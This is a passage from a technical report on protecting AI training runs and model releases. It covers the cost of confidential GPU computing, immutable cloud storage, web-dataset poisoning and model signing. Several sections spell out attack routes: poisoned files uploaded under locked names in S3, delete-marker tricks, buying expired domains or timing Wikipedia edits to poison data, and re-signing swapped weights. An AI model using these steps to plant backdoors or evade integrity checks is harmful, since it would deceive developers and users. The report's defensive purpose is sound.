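The dollar amounts in the LoRA rows are too high for most runs, because LoRA is cheap and few LoRA runs cost a million dollars. The same losses would add $420 to $480 to a $1,000 job.

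The developer also loses time. A 60-day run would take 68 days at the bf16 rate and 76 days at the rate for fully fine-tuning Llama. Renting more GPUs could shorten the run, but then more GPUs would have to exchange gradients. The electricity bill probably rises by less than the rental bill, since Asad and Grunseid found that GPUs draw less power while they wait.

Making training steps replayable for auditors slows training further, by 13% on short sequences in Xia and colleagues' tests. Nobody seems to have tested this together with confidential computing, but if the two slowdowns multiply, a job that needs 1.27 times the GPU time for confidential computing alone would need about 1.43 times for both.

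### Why the results differ so much

Lee and colleagues measured encryption between GPUs using their own programs rather than NVIDIA's encryption, because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for the set-up they wanted to study. Their programs ran on the GPUs' general-purpose processing units, whereas Blackwell has dedicated hardware for this work.

They compared their programs with a real H100 in confidential mode. The times differed by 1.3% on average for the language models and by up to 16% for the image models. But a single GPU has no other GPU to exchange gradients with, so this test checked only the copies between the CPU and the GPU. It did not measure the gradient exchange, which caused most of the slowdown.

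The choice of workload increased the overhead. GPT-2-XL, an old language model, filled so much of each GPU's memory that the researchers could train on only one example per GPU at a time. A gradient is the same size however many examples it comes from, so each step involved very little computation but still required the GPUs to exchange full-sized gradients.

PyTorch, the training software they used, also splits this exchange into many parts. It collects gradients in "buckets" and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full. With n GPUs, a ring all-reduce has 2(n − 1) rounds, and in each round a GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another. For k buckets, this makes

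4 × k × (n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions per GPU in every training step. ResNet-50, a small image model, needed five all-reduces, which comes to 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2-XL needed 142, which comes to 1,704.

Larger buckets greatly reduced the time spent encrypting and checking transfers. On two GPUs, the default setting produced 145 transfers. A bucket limit of 400 megabytes reduced this to nine, each of which took 1.6 times as long to encrypt and check. The total time therefore fell from the equivalent of 145 default transfers to about 14. A limit of 800 megabytes was worse than 400 because it still left eight transfers, and each took 2.69 times as long.

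Lee and colleagues report that, on four GPUs, the larger buckets made GPT-2-XL training 7.31 times faster, leaving it 3.03 times slower than unprotected training. These figures don't fit the original 41.6-fold slowdown, since a 7.31-fold improvement would leave training 5.7 times slower. Whichever figure is right, the result shows that many small encrypted exchanges can slow training badly, but it is a less reliable guide to the slowdown on a Blackwell server.

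Another of their tests may be closer to current practice. They trained GPT-2-XL on two GPUs using fully sharded data parallelism, which divides the weights among the GPUs instead of giving each a full copy. The emulated encryption made training only 21% slower, about the same as the results from real hardware.

The smaller differences between the two company benchmarks are harder to explain. Asad and Grunseid attribute all the performance they lost in training to encrypted communication between GPUs. That can't fully explain Verma and Drean's results, because their H200s lost 18% of their performance with no encryption on NVLink. Slower kernel launches and the fixed delay per exchange probably contributed. The two teams also used different training software, and a program that launches many small kernels would slow down more.

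LoRA's larger slowdown fits this explanation. LoRA updates so few weights that each step involves less arithmetic, but the CPU still has to launch the kernels and coordinate the GPUs. The fixed delays therefore take up a larger share of each step.

Confidential mode's overhead was 24% with FP8. Asad and Grunseid suggest that this is because FP8 shortens the step, so communication makes up more of it. But in their tests FP8 was slower than bf16 even without confidential mode, at 14.5 seconds a step against 13.95. A possible explanation is that FP8 training needs extra small operations to track the range of the numbers, and confidential mode adds a delay to each. The paper's summary gives the training overhead as "10 to 13%" and leaves out the FP8 result.

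A difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence. Verma and Drean's training figures come from one run in each mode. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% performance loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. They now restart the machine before every test.

NVIDIA advertises much smaller losses, of 1 to 7.5% on eight B300s, but it tested only inference. For full training on one server, 10 to 30% more GPU time is a sensible planning range. A developer can get a better figure by running the actual job for about a hundred steps with confidential mode on and again with it off, as Verma and Drean did.

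### Training across several servers

A large pretraining run may use hundreds of servers, whose GPUs exchange gradients over a network. Asad and Grunseid report that on their B200 system, too, confidential mode stops the network card from reading the GPU's memory directly. Gradients therefore have to pass through two bounce buffers, one in each server.

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the overhead of confidential training. Verma and Drean tested single servers, and Yin and Wang left networks between servers to future work. Lee and colleagues only predicted that encryption on the CPU would become the main bottleneck.

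A rough estimate is still possible. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on servers that each hold one copy of it, divided among eight GPUs. The gradient uses two bytes per parameter. The GPUs in each server first combine their gradients over NVLink, so that each holds the sum for one-eighth of the model. They then exchange these parts with the other servers.

Whole gradient: 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

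Part held by each GPU: 140 / 8 = 17.5 GB

Data each GPU sends in an all-reduce across many servers: about 2 × 17.5 = 35 GB

Time over a 50 GB/s network link: 35 / 50 = 0.7 seconds

Time through a 10 GB/s bounce buffer: 35 / 10 = 3.5 seconds

How much this matters depends on how long the GPUs spend calculating. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model with about 70 billion parameters, trained with four million tokens per step on 1,024 GPUs that each perform 600 trillion useful operations a second, the calculation in each step takes about 2.7 seconds.

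If the exchange could run entirely in the background, the ordinary system's 0.7-second exchange would add no time, and a step would take 2.7 seconds. The confidential system would need 3.5 seconds, nearly 30% longer. With no overlap, a step would take 6.2 seconds instead of 3.4, about 80% longer. The true slowdown may be closer to 80%, since confidential mode interferes with background copying. These delays would add to the losses inside each server.

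The slower network path would add proportionally less time on a smaller cluster. With 256 GPUs and the same batch, the calculation takes about 11 seconds, and the slower path adds between 0% and 23%.

The real overhead could be higher or lower than these estimates. They assume that a GPU can send and receive at 10 gigabytes a second at the same time. If both directions share one processor core for encryption, the exchange could take up to 7 seconds. The estimates also leave out the second round of encryption that protects the data on the network. But Yin and Wang reached 34 gigabytes a second on a B300 by dividing the copies among several processes. At that speed the exchange would take about one second, but the developer would have to adapt the training software to work this way.

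A badly configured job could be far slower. When Yin and Wang switched NVLink off, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to ordinary network software and transferred only about 10 megabytes a second. At that speed, exchanging 35 gigabytes once would take almost an hour. The low speed suggests an untuned fallback rather than a hardware limit, but a developer should check for it before starting a long run.

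Larger groups of GPUs connected by NVLink would reduce the problem. NVIDIA lists its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, as in full production. If all 72 first combined their gradients, each would send only about 4 gigabytes outside the rack, which would take 0.4 seconds even at 10 gigabytes a second. But as an earlier section explained, it isn't clear which software supports confidential computing on these racks.

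### TDISP

The industry intends to replace the bounce buffer with the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which lets a confidential virtual machine admit a device, such as a GPU, to its trusted environment. The virtual machine requests a lock on the device's settings, checks the device's identity and attestation, and then accepts or refuses it. An accepted device can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. Hardware at each end encrypts the PCIe link, so the CPU no longer has to encrypt every copy in software.

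Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the CPU, GPU, firmware and drivers must all support TDISP. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must pass the encrypted traffic through. For training across servers, the network card must support TDISP too. Asad and Grunseid expect that the card could then read GPU memory directly again, within the protected environment.

The operating system also has to support each step, and Linux was still only part of the way there in the spring of 2026. For AMD processors, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, divides the work into four phases:

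1. Encrypt the PCIe link.
2. Let the virtual machine lock and accept a device.
3. Give the device secure access to memory.
4. Add attestation of the device.

Kardashevskiy's proposed code, from February, covers the second phase. Xu's (2026) proposal for Intel processors, also titled *PCI/TSM*, covers only link encryption. Xu sent it in March and hoped to get it into Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive". The code for Arm processors, *coco/TSM*, was still a request for comments. In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support they needed was not yet shipping for their system.

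TDISP won't remove all the overhead. GPUs will still have to encrypt their NVLink traffic, and Blackwell's switches won't be able to add the encrypted gradients. TDISP would probably help most with training across servers, where the bounce buffer causes the largest slowdown.

Until TDISP works end to end, confidential computing is easiest to justify for jobs that fit on one server. Verma and Drean's tests show that these jobs include fully fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model. Post-training usually costs much less than pretraining, so a 27% increase in its cost is a smaller sum.

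### Reducing the overhead

Losing profiling tools and reliable GPU timers, as described earlier, makes a slowdown harder to diagnose. Faulty timers can also cause a slowdown, because some training and inference software times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. If the timings are wrong, it may keep a slow one. NVIDIA avoids this by using a different clock on the GPU, as do Asad and Grunseid.

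Asad and Grunseid could trace individual commands only in a debugging mode that slowed the GPU. They used those runs to find out where the time went and measured speed separately. A training team can similarly find slow kernels with confidential mode off, then compare the total time per step in both modes.

Much of the evidence on tuning comes from inference, so developers should test each of these changes on their own training job:

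- **Record repeated work as CUDA graphs.** Verma and Drean call running without them the most expensive mistake possible in confidential mode.
- **Exchange gradients in fewer, larger pieces.** Developers can enlarge PyTorch's buckets, or add up the gradients from several small batches before exchanging them. The second method makes the effective batch larger, which may change how well the model learns.
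- **Avoid splitting each layer across more GPUs than necessary.** When Asad and Grunseid served a model on four B200s instead of eight, the confidential-computing loss fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and the model kept 94% of its speed.
- **Try bf16 before FP8.** FP8 lost to bf16 in the one confidential training test that compared them.
- **Keep the model and optimizer state in GPU memory.** Some training methods save space by moving the optimizer state to the CPU, but then it has to pass through the bounce buffer.
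- **Use ordinary memory for copies.** Programmers usually "pin" memory, fixing it in place so that the GPU can fetch from it faster. In Verma and Drean's tests, pinned memory fell from 56 gigabytes a second to between 4 and 11, while ordinary memory fell only from 19 to 15.
- **Update the encryption software.** NVIDIA recommends version 3.5.0 or later of OpenSSL, which uses newer processor instructions to encrypt faster.
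- **Keep the GPU driver loaded.** NVIDIA calls this setting persistence mode. Without it, an idle driver may shut down and destroy the keys it shares with the GPU, which then needs a full reset.

Better software can also shorten restarts. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model onto a confidential B300 with a standard loader. Their own loader, which divides the copying among several secure channels and opens them in advance, took 8.4 seconds. A large run that crashes often would benefit from the same approach when it reloads checkpoints, which also contain the optimizer state and can be several times the size of the model.

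Some of these improvements require patched training software or new code, which the developer should review and measure in the same way as the training script.

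## Storage that cannot be rewritten

Hashes can reveal that somebody has changed a dataset or a checkpoint, but they can't restore the original. Immutable storage preserves the original. Cloud companies market it largely to banks and brokers, whose regulators require records that nobody can alter, and to firms worried about ransomware.

### How object lock works

Amazon's cloud storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, describes how to lock a file:

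1. The developer turns on versioning for the bucket. From then on, an upload under an existing name creates a new version with its own ID and leaves the older versions in place.
2. The developer uploads a file and gives that version a retain-until date. A bucket can also have a default period, which S3 applies to every upload that doesn't specify its own.
3. Until that date, S3 rejects any request to delete the version permanently.
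4. After that date, S3 keeps the version, but anyone with the ordinary permission to delete it can do so.

The developer also chooses one of two modes for the lock. In governance mode, users with a special permission can remove the lock or delete the file. In compliance mode nobody can, not even the root user, who otherwise has complete control of the account. The developer can lengthen a compliance lock but never shorten it, and the only way to delete the file early is to delete the whole AWS account.

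Governance mode is weaker than it sounds because Amazon's web console automatically adds the override to delete requests. An administrator with permission to bypass the lock, or an intruder with that administrator's login, can therefore delete a locked checkpoint without deliberately requesting the bypass.

A legal hold is a lock that lasts until somebody removes it. AWS notes that it stays in force even when an administrator overrides governance mode. AWS's *Protecting data with Amazon S3 Object Lock* suggests using one for a dataset that must stay fixed until a project ends. But any user who has permission to place legal holds can also remove them, so they protect better against accidents than against insiders.

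S3's "variable retention" suits a training run better, because nobody knows exactly when a run will finish. The developer turns on an event hold and sets a period, such as 90 days. When the run ends, the developer releases the hold, and the data stays locked for another 90 days. In compliance mode, an intruder who released the hold early would still have to wait 90 days to delete anything.

Google Cloud and Microsoft offer similar locks for single files, and both can also lock a whole container. Google Cloud calls its container version Bucket Lock. The services differ in how they treat a new upload under a locked file's name.

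| Service | Removable lock | Permanent lock | New upload under a locked name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 Object Lock | Governance mode | Compliance mode | Accepted as a new version |
| Google Object Retention Lock | Unlocked | Locked | Accepted if versioning is on, otherwise rejected |
| Google Bucket Lock | Unlocked policy | Locked policy | Accepted if versioning is on, otherwise rejected |
| Azure version-level policy | Unlocked policy | Locked policy | Accepted as a new version |
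| Azure container-level policy | Unlocked policy | Locked policy | Rejected |

### A poisoned file under the same name

On S3, a lock protects one version of a file, but anyone with upload permission can still add a new version under the same name. Suppose a developer uploads a data file, shard-003, on 1 March and locks it in compliance mode for 90 days. S3 gives this version an ID, which we can call A. On 10 March, an intruder with a stolen upload key uploads a copy under the same name, with a few poisoned documents added. S3 stores the copy as version B and makes it the current version.

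Version A is still locked and unchanged. But when the training job crashes on 11 March and restarts, it requests "shard-003" and receives version B. The lock has worked as Amazon describes, yet the model trains on the poisoned file. If the bucket locks every upload by default, S3 has locked version B too, so the developer can't delete it until its lock expires.

Microsoft describes the same behaviour for Azure's version-level policies. But Azure's container-level policies reject an overwrite even after the retention period has expired, according to Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*. After expiry, somebody could still delete the old file and upload another in its place.

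Developers on S3 can fix this by pinning versions. The job then reads version A of shard-003 even if an intruder uploads version B. The job needs a list of approved version IDs, and an intruder who can edit that list can replace A with B, so the developer should sign the list or put it in the job's measured image.

The job should also check the data against its approved Merkle root as it loads. This check detects version B however it reached the job, but the job then has to stop or find the right file. Version pinning lets the job continue with the original.

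Another option is to make S3 reject the second upload. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* describes a header, If-None-Match, that makes S3 store a file only if its name isn't already in use and otherwise return an error. An attacker would leave out the header, so the protection depends on making it compulsory. Bucket owners have been able to require it since November 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations* (2024).

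Even a compulsory header leaves a gap, because S3 checks only the current version. An ordinary delete request, which doesn't name a version, succeeds even on a locked file. S3 keeps the data and adds a delete marker, a placeholder that makes the name look unused. An intruder who can delete as well as upload can therefore take these steps:

1. Send an ordinary delete request for shard-003. S3 adds a delete marker and keeps version A.
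2. Upload the poisoned file with the required header. The current version is a delete marker, so S3 accepts the upload.
3. Wait for the job to ask for shard-003 by name.

The developer can close this gap by withholding delete permission from accounts that upload data. Since September 2025, S3 has also offered conditional deletes, which require the client to supply the file's ETag, a code that changes with the file's contents. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets* (2025) presents this as a way to prevent accidental deletions. Conditional deletes wouldn't stop an intruder who can read the file, because they can look up the ETag.

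According to AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets*, S3's copy command cannot copy files into a bucket that requires conditional writes. A team that normally copies approved files from a staging bucket would have to download them and upload them again.

A developer who can adopt only one of these measures should check each file's hash at load, because this also catches changes made after the file has left S3.

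### Other ways around a lock

A delete marker can disrupt a run even if no file has been poisoned. A job that requests a checkpoint by name gets an error, as though the file were gone. The developer can recover the checkpoint by removing the marker or requesting the version by ID, but the GPUs may sit idle until somebody works out what happened.

An attacker can also wait for the lock to expire. If the developer locks a dataset for 30 days and the run takes 60, the files can be deleted during the second half of the run. On S3, an uploader may also be able to choose a short lock, because a retention period set on an individual file overrides the bucket's default, but the bucket's owner can require a minimum period. Azure has a similar weakness because a custom policy set at upload starts out unlocked even if the container's default is locked.

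If someone destroys the key used to encrypt a developer's checkpoints, the checkpoints become unreadable even though the storage lock preserves them. Google Cloud doesn't let customers destroy a key in its key service while that key still encrypts locked files. S3's lock doesn't protect the key, so the developer has to restrict who can delete keys as well as who can delete data.

Google's locks also don't cover the editable metadata attached to a file. If a team stored the file's approved hash there, an intruder could change the hash.

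The lock also protects only data inside the storage service. Reading from cloud storage is slower than reading from a local disk, so training clusters often copy data to disks near the GPUs. Those copies are ordinary files that somebody with access to the cluster can edit. The job will then train on the edited copy while the locked original stays intact. A hash check catches this only if it runs after the data is copied for the last time.

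Training programs often also keep a small file that names the latest checkpoint. This file changes with every save, so the developer can't lock it against new versions. An intruder who edits it can make a restarted job resume from an older checkpoint. The developer could instead write a new numbered, locked entry for each checkpoint and have the job start only from the one with the highest number.

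### Recovering a clean state

Locked storage works best against attacks like that of the Beijing engineer who deleted 89 terabytes of models and data. If the company had kept the files on S3 in compliance mode, an ordinary delete command would have added only delete markers, which staff could have removed, and a command to delete particular versions would have failed.

Recovery is also the best reason to lock checkpoints. If an intruder corrupts the weights on day 20 of a run, a developer with a locked checkpoint from day 19 loses about a day's computation. Without one, they might have to start again. The developer should also keep copies under a separate AWS account with different administrators, since deleting an account removes even compliance-locked files. AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock* recommends automatic replication for this. Replication runs in the background, so the newest checkpoint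 may not have reached the second account when something goes wrong.

To use any of this, the developer has to know when the tampering began. The sabotage alleged at ByteDance lasted about five months, so if the team had kept checkpoints for only 30 days, it would have ended up with none from before the sabotage began. It would therefore make sense to keep a few old checkpoints much longer than the rest.

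Datasets are different because an attacker may have poisoned them before they were locked. The lock then preserves the poisoned documents, and every checkpoint trained on enough of them may contain the resulting backdoor. An early checkpoint trained on only a few of them might still be usable, but finding it requires knowing which documents were poisoned and when the job read them. The locked copy is still valuable as evidence, because auditors and investigators need the exact data.

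Logs need a storage rule that lets programs add lines but not change old ones. Azure's container-level policies offer this option, and each addition restarts the retention period. Under a 90-day policy, a log that a job writes to for ten days stays locked until 100 days after the first entry. On S3, the job has to save each batch of log lines as a separate file. Both methods also preserve entries that were false when written. If the ByteDance logs showed a false step size, as the intern's former colleagues allege, immutable storage would have kept the false number.

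### Web data that changes before anyone locks it

Many public datasets contain only a list of web addresses with captions or labels. Each user downloads the files separately, perhaps years after the dataset's makers looked at them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines what can happen to the files in between, and is the source of the earlier figure of $60 for poisoning part of LAION-400M.

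Web domains expire when their owners stop paying for them, and then anyone can buy them and control what future users download from those addresses. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets and found that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each. One of them, COYO-700M, was released during their study. On its first day, $1,000 could already have bought control of 0.1% of it, because domains had expired during the nearly a year its makers spent collecting it.

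To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered the requests only with errors, and tested poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M instead. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

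They proposed that dataset makers publish a hash of every image, so that users could discard any file that had changed. The makers of six datasets did so. But web images also change for harmless reasons, such as when a site resizes its pictures. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who kept only the matching images would have lost two-thirds of the dataset. Looser "perceptual" hashes, which ignore small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

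Dataset makers have responded unevenly. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper came without hashes. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) stores the images itself, partly because other people can change what a web link leads to. It could do this legally because its makers understood the images to be in the public domain. In July 2026, *Theia* (2026) still had to rebuild the Incidents1M dataset from a list of addresses. Its downloader checked that each file was complete and replaced every dead link with another from the list. These steps ensure a full set of valid images, but not that each image is the original.

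Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, measured how much users could rebuild of a text dataset drawn from German university websites between 2012 and 2025. They released web addresses and descriptions instead of the text, because European copyright law leaves it unclear whether they may share the text. In August 2026, they could still download only 36% of a sample of web pages and 40% of the PDFs from those addresses. The figures were higher for the most recent crawl, at 75% and 83%.

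Idahl and colleagues also found that 23% of the PDFs were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. Their software extracted the same text as before from only 36% of those identical files, because the program that reads text from page images doesn't give the same result every time. A developer who keeps only hashes of the extracted text would get false alarms. It is safer to hash and lock both the original file and the text the model will train on.

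Developers who crawl the web themselves avoid the gap between listing and downloading, since they can lock each page as soon as they fetch it. The poison may already be on the page by then, however. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that a planted comment would get into a training set. About 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters:

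0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. That is a lot of work for a person but feasible for an automated program, and neither a hash nor a lock would help prevent it.

Locking data too early can preserve malicious edits that would otherwise have been undone. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism, but many training datasets use its twice-monthly snapshots, and a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page at the time. Carlini and colleagues could predict when Wikipedia would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker who timed edits this way could poison 6.5% of the articles in the English snapshot, if nothing else stopped them. Rate limits and bans would make the real figure much lower.

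"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make during that time. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A developer could do the same with other moderated sources, approving the data for training only after the wait. The raw copy is also worth locking against changes so that it can serve as evidence, provided the training job can't read it by mistake.

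### What it costs

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft charges extra for the lock. The cost comes from keeping more data, since Amazon bills for every version it retains.

Checkpoints take up the most space. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. A common checkpoint format uses 2 bytes per parameter for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy and 4 for each of the two averages, which makes 14. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

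One checkpoint: 70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 GB

Hourly checkpoints for 30 days: 720 × 980 GB ≈ 706 TB

Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists Amazon's standard 2026 prices for its US East region: $0.023 per gigabyte a month for the first 50 terabytes, $0.022 for the next 450 and $0.021 above that. The monthly bill for a full 30 days of checkpoints is then:

50,000 × $0.023 + 450,000 × $0.022 + 206,000 × $0.021 ≈ $15,400

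A 60-day run that kept every checkpoint for 30 days would cost about $31,000 in storage, because the stored checkpoints take a month to build up and another to expire. If the run used 1,024 GPUs at $2 an hour each, they would cost about $2.9 million. Storage would add about 1% to that, far less than confidential computing does.

The developer can spend much less by keeping every hourly checkpoint for two days and one checkpoint a day for the rest of the month. That leaves about 76 checkpoints, or 75 terabytes, which cost roughly $1,700 a month to store. Storing the nine or so weekly checkpoints from the run would cost about $200 a month, so it seems worth keeping them for at least a year.

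A mistake in compliance mode can cost more than the planned storage. If a script locked that month of hourly checkpoints for a year instead of 30 days, the developer would owe about $185,000 and couldn't delete them early without closing the account. An intruder could run up the bill deliberately by uploading large files with long locks. S3 lets the bucket's owner limit the damage by setting a maximum retention period.

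There seems to be no published measurement of how much object lock slows a training job. The lock itself probably adds little delay, since S3 only stores a date with each version and checks it when somebody tries to delete the file. The hash checks that go with it take longer, but 128 servers that each checked their own share of a 980-gigabyte checkpoint would need about a minute and a half at the speed Duddu and colleagues recorded.

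The lock can also rule out some fast ways of moving data. Google Cloud advises against parallel composite uploads, which send a large file in pieces and join them afterwards, because each piece would stay locked and take up space. Azure's immutability policies don't work on accounts that use NFS 3.0, a common way to make remote storage look like a local disk. A team that depends on NFS must keep its locked copies in another account.

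### When the law requires deletion

A developer may have to delete data that it has locked in storage that prevents deletion. People can ask for the removal of their personal details, a copyright owner can win a court order, and some material is illegal to keep at all. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that the LAION image datasets, which were distributed only as links, are no longer public because they contained child sexual abuse material. A developer who had downloaded the images and locked them in compliance mode would have had no ordinary way to remove them.

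Personal data is a more common problem. Idahl and colleagues automatically labelled the German web pages in their dataset and flagged personal information in 11% of them. They warn that an archived copy can keep a person's name or contact details after a university has removed them from its website. Deleting pictures doesn't always solve the problem. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined an image dataset in which many links no longer worked but the captions remained, and some mentioned invoices, social security numbers and credit cards.

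Governance mode allows deletion, but whoever holds the override can also destroy clean data. A better compromise might be a short compliance lock that the developer keeps renewing. For example, the developer could lock each file for 30 days and reset the lock to 30 days every week. To delete a file, they would stop renewing its lock and wait up to 30 days. An intruder who stopped the renewals would have to wait at least 23 days before deleting anything, which gives the developer time to notice. This would suit many privacy requests, but not illegal images that the developer has to remove at once.

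The developer could also encrypt each document with its own key before uploading it, and destroy the key when someone has a right to have the document removed. The locked file would stay in storage, but nobody could read it. Lawyers would have to decide whether that counts as deletion in a given country, and managing billions of keys would be a lot of work. It may be more practical to check for illegal material before locking anything, and to keep sources likely to contain personal data in separate files with shorter lock periods.

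Deleting a document also prevents auditors from replaying the training steps that used it, so an attacker might file a false privacy complaint to get rid of evidence of poisoning. Before deleting a document, the developer should check whether it is part of an investigation and record who asked for its removal.

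## Signed models and model registries

A storage lock can protect the stored copy of an approved model, but not copies made elsewhere. The developer copies the model into a registry, and the servers that run it download it from there, sometimes through another company's catalogue. Someone who can change the files at any of these points can substitute a poisoned model. Model signing lets the program that loads the weights check that the files are the ones the developer signed.

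### How signing works

A model is usually a folder of files, including the weights in several parts, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing such a folder, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that comes down to four steps:

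1. The signing program computes a hash of every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which the developer publishes beside the model. The model's own files don't change.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how to check a signed model. The verifier first decides whether the organisation's policy allows this signer. It then checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the manifest, rejecting the whole model if any hash doesn't match. CoSAI recommends checking just before the program loads the model into memory, because somebody could change the files after an earlier check.

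Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file is signed separately, people could mix files from different versions and every signature would still be valid. A single signature over the manifest ties the files together.

The manifest also has to include everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the files that add text around a user's message before the model sees it. The attack still worked when only the weights were signed. Signing and verifying the whole release would stop it, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do this because they treat templates and configuration files as code that anyone may adjust.

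### Whose key signs the model

OMS works with several kinds of key. The simplest is a long-lived private key, which the developer keeps secret while publishing the matching public key. A thief who copies the private key can sign poisoned models for as long as users trust the public one. After a theft, the developer has to give everyone a new public key and convince them that it isn't the attacker's. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, gives this problem as a reason to avoid long-lived keys.

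A company can instead run a certificate authority, which signs a certificate stating that a key belongs to, say, the release team. Verifiers need only the authority's root certificate, so the company can replace the team's key without contacting every user. But somebody could still steal the team's private key.

Sigstore ties signatures to an identity instead of a stored key. A training job generates a new key pair and proves its identity with a token from the platform it runs on. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the new key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Users can still verify the signature years later, because a timestamped record shows that the job signed while the certificate was valid. An intruder who finds the old private key can't make valid new signatures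 with it, but one who obtains the job's identity token can request a new certificate.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What an attacker needs | Recovery after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The developer's public key | The private key | Give every user a new public key |
| Organisation's certificate | The root certificate and the signer's name | The private key, or control of the authority | Revoke the certificate and issue another |
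| Sigstore certificate | The expected identity, who vouches for it, and Sigstore's root certificate | A way to log in as that identity | Secure the account and check the log for false signatures |

A cluster with no internet connection can't use the public Sigstore service. Its owner can use one of the other methods or run a private copy of Sigstore.

### The transparency log

Sigstore records each signing event in a transparency log, and the verification tool checks that the log contains the model's signature. An attacker who signs as the developer therefore has to leave an entry that the developer can see.

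*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) compares this with Certificate Transparency, a logging system for website certificates developed in response to the 2011 hack of the certificate authority DigiNotar. Both logs let the owner of a name find out if someone else has used it, but neither guarantees that an entry is legitimate.

Suppose a developer's release job signs a model on 3 June, and a second entry under the same identity appears in the log on 9 June, when no job was running. A program that compares the log with the developer's list of releases would raise an alarm within minutes. If nobody monitors the log, the second model passes verification like the first, and the entry becomes useful only when somebody investigates. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity,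 but describes Sigstore's monitoring program as still in development.

The monitor should compare hashes as well as dates, because an attacker who takes over the real release job can sign a poisoned model at the expected time. Only the hash would then differ from the training job's record.

Signatures made with a long-lived key or an ordinary certificate don't depend on this log, so someone who steals such a key can sign a model without leaving a public trace.

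### One swapped weight file

Suppose a developer signs a four-file model using an identity called release-job. An intruder with write access to the registry then replaces the second weight file with a poisoned one. As in the earlier Merkle tree example, the two-character hashes are invented.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 3b | 3b |
| Tokenizer | 91 | 91 |
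| Weights, part 1 | c7 | c7 |
| Weights, part 2 | 5e | d0 |

The verifier finds d0 instead of the expected 5e and reports an error. In a real example from Red Hat's guide, the tool reported "Verification succeeded" for a signed copy of IBM's Granite model, then "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch" after the configuration file was deleted. The developer can find the affected file by comparing the two columns of hashes.

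The intruder might also change 5e to d0 in the manifest, but then release-job's signature no longer matches the manifest. So the intruder signs the new manifest with their own Sigstore account. This signature is valid and every hash matches, so whether the attack works depends on how the loading program checks signatures.

| What the intruder does | Loader never verifies | Loader accepts any valid signer | Loader accepts only release-job |
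|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the file | Loads poisoned model | Refuses | Refuses |
| Swaps the file and signs with their own account | Loads poisoned model | Loads poisoned model | Refuses |
| Swaps the file and deletes the signature | Loads poisoned model | Refuses if it treats a missing signature as a failure | Refuses if it treats a missing signature as a failure |
| Restores an older model signed by release-job | Loads old model | Loads old model | Loads old model |

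The OMS tool's Sigstore command takes the expected identity as an input. A badly written script could still copy that identity from the signature file, which would let an attacker choose it.

In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026), a software engineer proposes adding these checks to KServe, a widely used platform for running models. Kliukovkin argues that KServe must refuse to start a model if verification fails for any reason, including a missing signature or a crashed verifier, because an attacker who controls the storage can easily delete the signature. The same attacker can then keep the model offline, but Kliukovkin considers this better than running a poisoned one. The proposal also includes a warning-only mode meant for a short migration period, which gives no protection because the poisoned model still starts.

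### What a valid signature leaves open

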